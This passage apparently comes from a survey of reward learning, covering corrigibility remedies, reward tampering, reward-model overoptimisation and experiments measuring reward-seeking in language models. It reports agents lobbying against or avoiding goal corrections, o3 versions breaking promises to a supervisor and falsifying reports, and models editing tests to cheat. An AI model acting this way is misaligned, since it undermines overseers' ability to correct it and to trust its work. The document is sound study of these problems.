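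A second remedy adjusts the reward functions until their average is the same for every action, but this can produce strange goals. Suppose action A always leads to reward function R, while action B leads to R or R′ with equal probability. To make B average out to R, the method replaces its two outcomes with 1.5R − 0.5R′ and 0.5R + 0.5R′. Under the first, the agent gains by doing badly on R′, which neither original goal rewarded.

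A third remedy is to compensate the agent when people change its goal. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020), the agent receives this extra reward at the moment of the change:

compensation = expected return under the old goal − expected return under the new goal

In one simulation, an agent runs a car factory that can make ten cars per step. Petrol cars are worth 2 each and electric cars 1. After six steps, people decide to change the value of petrol cars to −2, but the agent can delay this by making one car fewer and lobbying. With 19 steps left, the agent can get 19 × 20 = 380 under the old goal and 19 × 10 = 190 under the new one, ignoring discounting. Without compensation, the agent lobbies, and if its lobbying is effective enough, the change never happens. Compensating the agent for the difference of 190 removes its reason to lobby, and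 it didn't lobby in any version of the simulation.

An indifferent agent plans as if its goal will never change. It doesn't prepare for new goals, and Armstrong points out that it will sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now. Holtman adds that the agent might dismantle the terminal people use to update its goals if it needs the parts. Compensation also gives the agent no incentive to find out what people want, and that incentive was one of the main attractions of pursuing a latent reward.

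### Tracing the incentive

Causal influence diagrams help to show which designs create a reason to tamper. They are graphs in which arrows run from causes to effects, and they mark the agent's decisions and the rewards it tries to maximise. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions through that thing to a reward. The diagrams can therefore show that a design creates no reason to tamper, but a path alone doesn't prove that a reason exists.

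*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) applies this to a grid with rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function initially rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects this function, and the agent can also change it by standing on certain tiles.

| What the agent maximises | What the best policy does |
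|---|---|
| Whatever the reward function pays at each step | Makes both rocks and diamonds valuable, then collects both |
| Its current reward function, allowing for how later changes would affect its behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Its current reward function, ignoring those effects | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |
| The latent reward, with the user's correction as evidence | Goes to the user at once, then collects diamonds |

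In the last design, no arrow runs from the agent's actions to the latent reward function. The user's feedback affects reward only by changing what the agent does next, so the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. This supports the original claim, assuming the feedback does not affect the world directly, reveals nothing about how the world works apart from the user's goal, and does not itself count as reward.

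An agent with a reason to seek information might do so harmfully, for example by forcefully interrogating its user. The agent's learning also depends on the likelihood, which the designers have to specify. Everitt and colleagues point out that the usual Boltzmann formula describes a person choosing sensibly, not feedback the agent has tampered with. A wrong likelihood can also make the agent ignore genuine feedback. If the cleaning robot wrongly believes that complaints about lost phones come from a faulty microphone, it will keep throwing phones away.

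## What happens when an estimated reward is optimised

An estimated reward can mislead an agent even without any tampering. Every reward model makes some errors, and an agent that searches for the plan with the highest estimated reward tends to find plans whose reward the model overestimates.

### Choosing the highest of many estimates

Suppose the cleaning robot has 100 plans for tidying a room, all worth exactly 5, and a reward model estimates each one with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. On average, the highest of the 100 estimates is about 7.5. The robot picks the plan with that estimate, which is the one with the largest error in its favour, and gets 5.

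Usually some plans really are better than others. Suppose the true rewards follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and so do the errors. A plan's true reward is then, on average, half its estimate. Out of 1,000 plans, the one that looks best has an estimate of about 4.6 and a true reward of about 2.3. Comparing more plans still increases the robot's true reward, but only by about half as much as it increases the estimate.

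Now suppose one plan in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model. This plan sweeps everything, including the phones, under the rug. Its estimated reward is 10, but its true reward is −5.

| Plans compared | Estimate, no flaw | True reward, no flaw | Estimate, with flaw | True reward, with flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.1 |
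| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.0 | −2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 10.0 | −5.0 |

With the flaw, the robot does best if it compares about 50 plans. If it compares 10,000, it will almost certainly find the rug plan and choose it. This is overoptimisation, which means pushing an estimated reward so far that the true reward falls. The estimated reward keeps rising, so the fall can't be detected from the estimates alone.

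### Measuring the decline

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. Using human judges would have required a huge number of labels, so they used a "gold" reward model instead. They trained a proxy reward model on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimised against the proxy and tracked the gold score. Overoptimisation occurred both with reinforcement learning and when they picked the answer with the highest proxy score out of n.

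For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained policy and the original one, and α and β depend on the reward model's size and data. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the score peaks at 1.8 when the divergence is 20 and falls back to zero at 148.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the overoptimization problem and may have made it worse.

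The 2022 study found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. In their simplified model, the gain over the original policy is at most

σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

K is the divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, and p is the fraction of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. With σ = 1 and p = 0.01, 600 comparisons limit the gain to 2.3, and 300,000 limit it to 4.2. With 300,000 comparisons, a divergence above 8.7 can't raise the limit further and risks overoptimisation. Picking the best of n answers uses a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 2.9 for 50 answers and 8.2 for 10,000.

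Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For each number of comparisons, M, they recorded the highest gold score from picking the best of up to 8,192 answers. In the tests without noise, a curve based on √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation. A curve based on log M did nearly as well with the smallest proxy, so the exact formula is less certain than the broader finding that the score rises only slowly with more data. The experiments did not use human judges or train a policy on the estimated rewards.

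### Why a low average error isn't enough

Designers usually check a reward model by its average error on a test set. The rug plan has an error of 15 but makes up only a thousandth of the plans, so it adds 0.015 to this average. A test on 500 random plans would miss it 61% of the time, but a robot that has found the plan will use it every night.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, show that this problem is general. A low enough average error guarantees a good policy, but the error may have to be very low. Suppose the rarest plan makes up a thousandth of the data. An average error of 0.0005 would then ensure that no estimate is off by more than 0.5, so the robot could lose at most 1 by choosing the plan with the highest estimate. But for any fixed limit on the average error, there are realistic datasets on which a reward model can stay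 within the limit and still lead to a bad policy.

It is also hard to find an estimated reward that is safe to optimise without limit. According to earlier work that Aouad and colleagues review, such a reward must rank policies in the same order as the true reward, except in trivial cases.

### Four remedies

One remedy is to keep collecting labels on what the current policy does. If a person checks the robot's top-rated plan from each batch of 1,000, they will see the rug plan in 63% of the batches, whereas they would need about 1,000 checks to find it by checking plans at random. Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent learned to play endless rallies when all its labels came from the start of training. The checks have to continue because a policy that can no longer use one flaw may find another, and they work only if the person looks under the rug.

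A second remedy penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy π₀, usually the model as it was before this stage of training:

maximise E[ r̂ ] − λ × divergence from π₀

The best policy under this objective makes each plan exp(r̂/λ) times as likely as before, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. In the example with the flaw, this gives:

| Penalty strength λ | Share of rug plans | Average true reward |
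|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 10% | −0.1 |
| 1 | 89% | −4.3 |

A strong penalty keeps the rug plan rare, but it also prevents most of the improvement. The penalty depends only on how much the policy has changed, not on whether the change is good. Fluri and colleagues prove that training with this kind of penalty can still produce a very bad policy. Rafailov and colleagues found overoptimisation in methods that also limit how far the policy moves.

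A third remedy is to train an ensemble of reward models and plan using the lowest of their estimates, as the cautious watering robot did. If each of three models overrates one plan in 1,000, and their errors are independent, all three overrate only one plan in a billion. Real models' errors often overlap, and Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but don't eliminate it. Pessimism can also help if the data cover good behaviour well enough. Aouad and colleagues cite a theoretical result showing that a policy trained on the most likely reward function can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds.

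The fourth remedy is to keep the whole posterior. In the example without the flaw, half of each estimate is error on average, so the posterior mean is half the estimate. A plan with an estimate of 4.6 has a posterior mean of 2.3, which is right on average. If the estimates are correct posterior means, the expected estimate of whatever the policy picks equals its expected true reward, so picking the plan with the highest estimate no longer exaggerates the expected reward. Aouad and colleagues use this fact in a proof.

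But the prior has to allow for the flaw. Fewer than one in a trillion ordinary plans would get an estimate of 10, so a robot whose prior includes such flaws can infer that it has found one, and will expect −5. If the prior leaves them out, the robot will halve the 10, expect +5 and choose the rug plan. Calculating an exact posterior for a large neural network is also impractical.

### Who does the inferring

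Even a perfect posterior might not reach the agent. In current practice, the reward model is usually part of the training system, and the policy is a separate network. The training system samples an action, calculates a number for it and changes the policy's parameters θ roughly as follows:

change in θ ∝ r̂ × ∇ log π(a | s)

Training makes an action more likely if its estimated reward is high and less likely if it is low. In practice, the training system often subtracts the average estimated reward first.

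The robot's first two candidate reward functions were "tidy", at 18%, and "careful", at 82%. A training system with this posterior would score binning a phone at −7.8. The policy would learn from that score to stop binning phones, but it would not learn that there were two candidates or that one question to the owner could settle which was right. A training system certain that binning a phone was worth −7.8 would change the policy in exactly the same way.

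Training a policy on an inferred reward therefore doesn't by itself produce an agent that pursues a hidden objective while uncertain what it is. The policy might learn rules such as "put phones on the shelf" without representing anyone's wishes. The earlier arguments for asking questions, leaving the off switch alone and seeing no value in a false signal concern an agent that chooses its actions using its own posterior over the reward.

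Training can teach a policy to infer goals if the goals vary between episodes and the policy can discover them, because a policy that watches, asks and adjusts then gets more reward than one that always does the same thing. AssistanceZero also trains its network to predict the goal. With a single fixed reward function, the policy can learn during training what scores well, and it gains much less reward by asking afterwards.

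### Testing whether models pursue their score

A model trained on numerical rewards might learn to pursue the rewards themselves. Researchers call this reward-seeking, and define it as working out what the grader (whatever scores the model's output) rewards and acting accordingly. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. A well-known game agent that steered a boat in circles to score points was reward hacking, but it wasn't reward-seeking because it had no concept of reward. A model that decides not to cheat on a test because the grader might notice is reward-seeking but not reward hacking.

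A reward-seeker and a model that pursues the intended goal behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right things. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore change what a model believes about its grader:

1. They generate thousands of articles, memos and other documents from a fictional world in which the grader wants one thing and another party, such as users, wants the opposite.
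2. They train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies the same tasks and measure how much more often the model does what the grader wants.

They don't state the preferences in the prompt, because the model might recognise a test. The conflict between the two parties also matters, because if the documents described only the grader's preference, a model might follow it assuming that users wanted the same thing.

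Most of the tests used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The researchers first tried the method on three models, each trained to please a different party: graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

A further experiment compared four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions favoured the grader more when it conflicted with users, leadership or a fictional EU law. Their choices in conflicts among the other three changed little, so they hadn't simply become more responsive to everything in the documents.

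In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
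| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewarded completion, so it didn't learn to lie from the documents. Its behaviour changed much more when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report.

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also supplied two models that it trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 to 15 percentage points.

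This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what it thinks its grader wants. But the increase during training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks, and was unclear in some of them. The evidence also doesn't show whether the model values reward for its own sake or uses it to protect some other goal.

Evidence from inside models supports the idea that they can take graders into account. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even though the model never mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing an internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

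vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents repeatedly before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a failure to find reward-seeking may only mean that the documents didn't work. Another possible explanation is that Olmo's training didn't favour reward-seeking.

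### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning is somewhat like natural selection, in that behaviour becomes more common when it earns more reward than the alternatives. Suppose half of a model's attempts are chatty, and chatty attempts succeed 60% of the time while quiet ones succeed 40%. If each attempt is copied in proportion to its success, 60% of the next attempts will be chatty, even if chattiness did nothing to cause the success.

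*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found this effect in a small simulated policy. The reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a trait that tended to go with quality still became more common. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used a similar equation to forecast real training runs. With one constant fitted to a single run, the predicted reward gains correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. The same approach predicted whether particular kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common under different reward functions.

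Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, develops a general framework for these pressures. It predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computing will favour strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

Suppose each training environment has a habit that works only there, and each habit starts out 1,000 times as common as reward-seeking, which works everywhere. Suppose also that there is enough training to double the weight of a successful strategy 12 times. With one environment, the habit and reward-seeking both double 12 times, so the habit stays 1,000 times as common. With training split evenly across 12 environments, each habit doubles only once while reward-seeking doubles 12 times, so reward-seeking ends up about twice as common as any one habit.

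*Physics of RL* similarly finds, in another toy model, that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare. A comment on *Physics of RL* points out that this happens only if what the model learns in one environment carries over to the others.

Doing what the user wants, like reward-seeking, works in many environments. A variety of environments favours both strategies over narrow habits, so variety alone can't explain why a model would become a reward-seeker. Reward-seeking has an advantage when the grader is wrong. If the grader gives full marks to a program that passes the tests without solving the problem, a reward-seeker gets a high score, while a model that follows the user's intentions may not. Better graders should therefore reduce the pressure towards reward-seeking, but they can't distinguish the two strategies when both score equally well.

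### Reward as a cause of behaviour, not its goal

Another view is that reward shapes what an agent does without becoming what it wants. The argument starts from the fact that reward arrives after the action and changes the network's parameters. When the robot receives +2 for binning a wrapper, training strengthens whatever led it to notice wrappers and carry them to the bin. Training doesn't have to give the robot a representation of the +2 or a desire for it.

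Training also reinforces only what the agent does, so a robot that has never touched its reward sensor has never been rewarded for touching it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* finds the same limit in its simulated policy, where a trait can't become more or less common if none of the available actions show it. By the time the robot is clever enough to understand its sensor, it may already care about clean floors. It could then predict that rigging the sensor would train it to stop cleaning, which would give it a reason to leave the sensor alone.

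This argument shows that reward-seeking isn't inevitable, and the weak effects in Olmo and the original Kimi K2.5 are consistent with it. The argument is weaker for language models than for the robot, because they are trained on text about graders before reinforcement learning begins. Even if reward-seeking is rare at first, training can make it more common. The argument also doesn't apply to an agent whose designers make reward its goal by programming it to predict rewards and choose the plan with the highest total.

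Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Its behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside its training, and the improvements lasted when people tried to provoke bad behaviour. Reinforcement learning can therefore spread good behaviour as well as bad. But a model that seeks reward might also do well on these benchmarks if it expected a grader to reward good behaviour, so the results don't show which goal the model learned.

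An agent that doesn't pursue its reward signal may not pursue the latent reward either. Højmark and colleagues cite the example of a game agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, and kept doing so when the coin was somewhere else. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Salient features strongly influenced what the agents did there, so an agent may learn to pursue something that is easy to notice.

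Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several other motivations close to reward-seeking are about as plausible and carry different risks. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* explains that reward depends on what a model does, not on how it decides to do it, so several motives can earn the same reward and scores can't show which one the model has. Which one it learns can depend on the strategies it happens to try first. A cleaning robot might put every phone on the shelf because its owner wants them back, because a grader gives points for it, or because it has learned to put shiny rectangles on shelves. On nights when only phones turn up, all three motives earn the same score.
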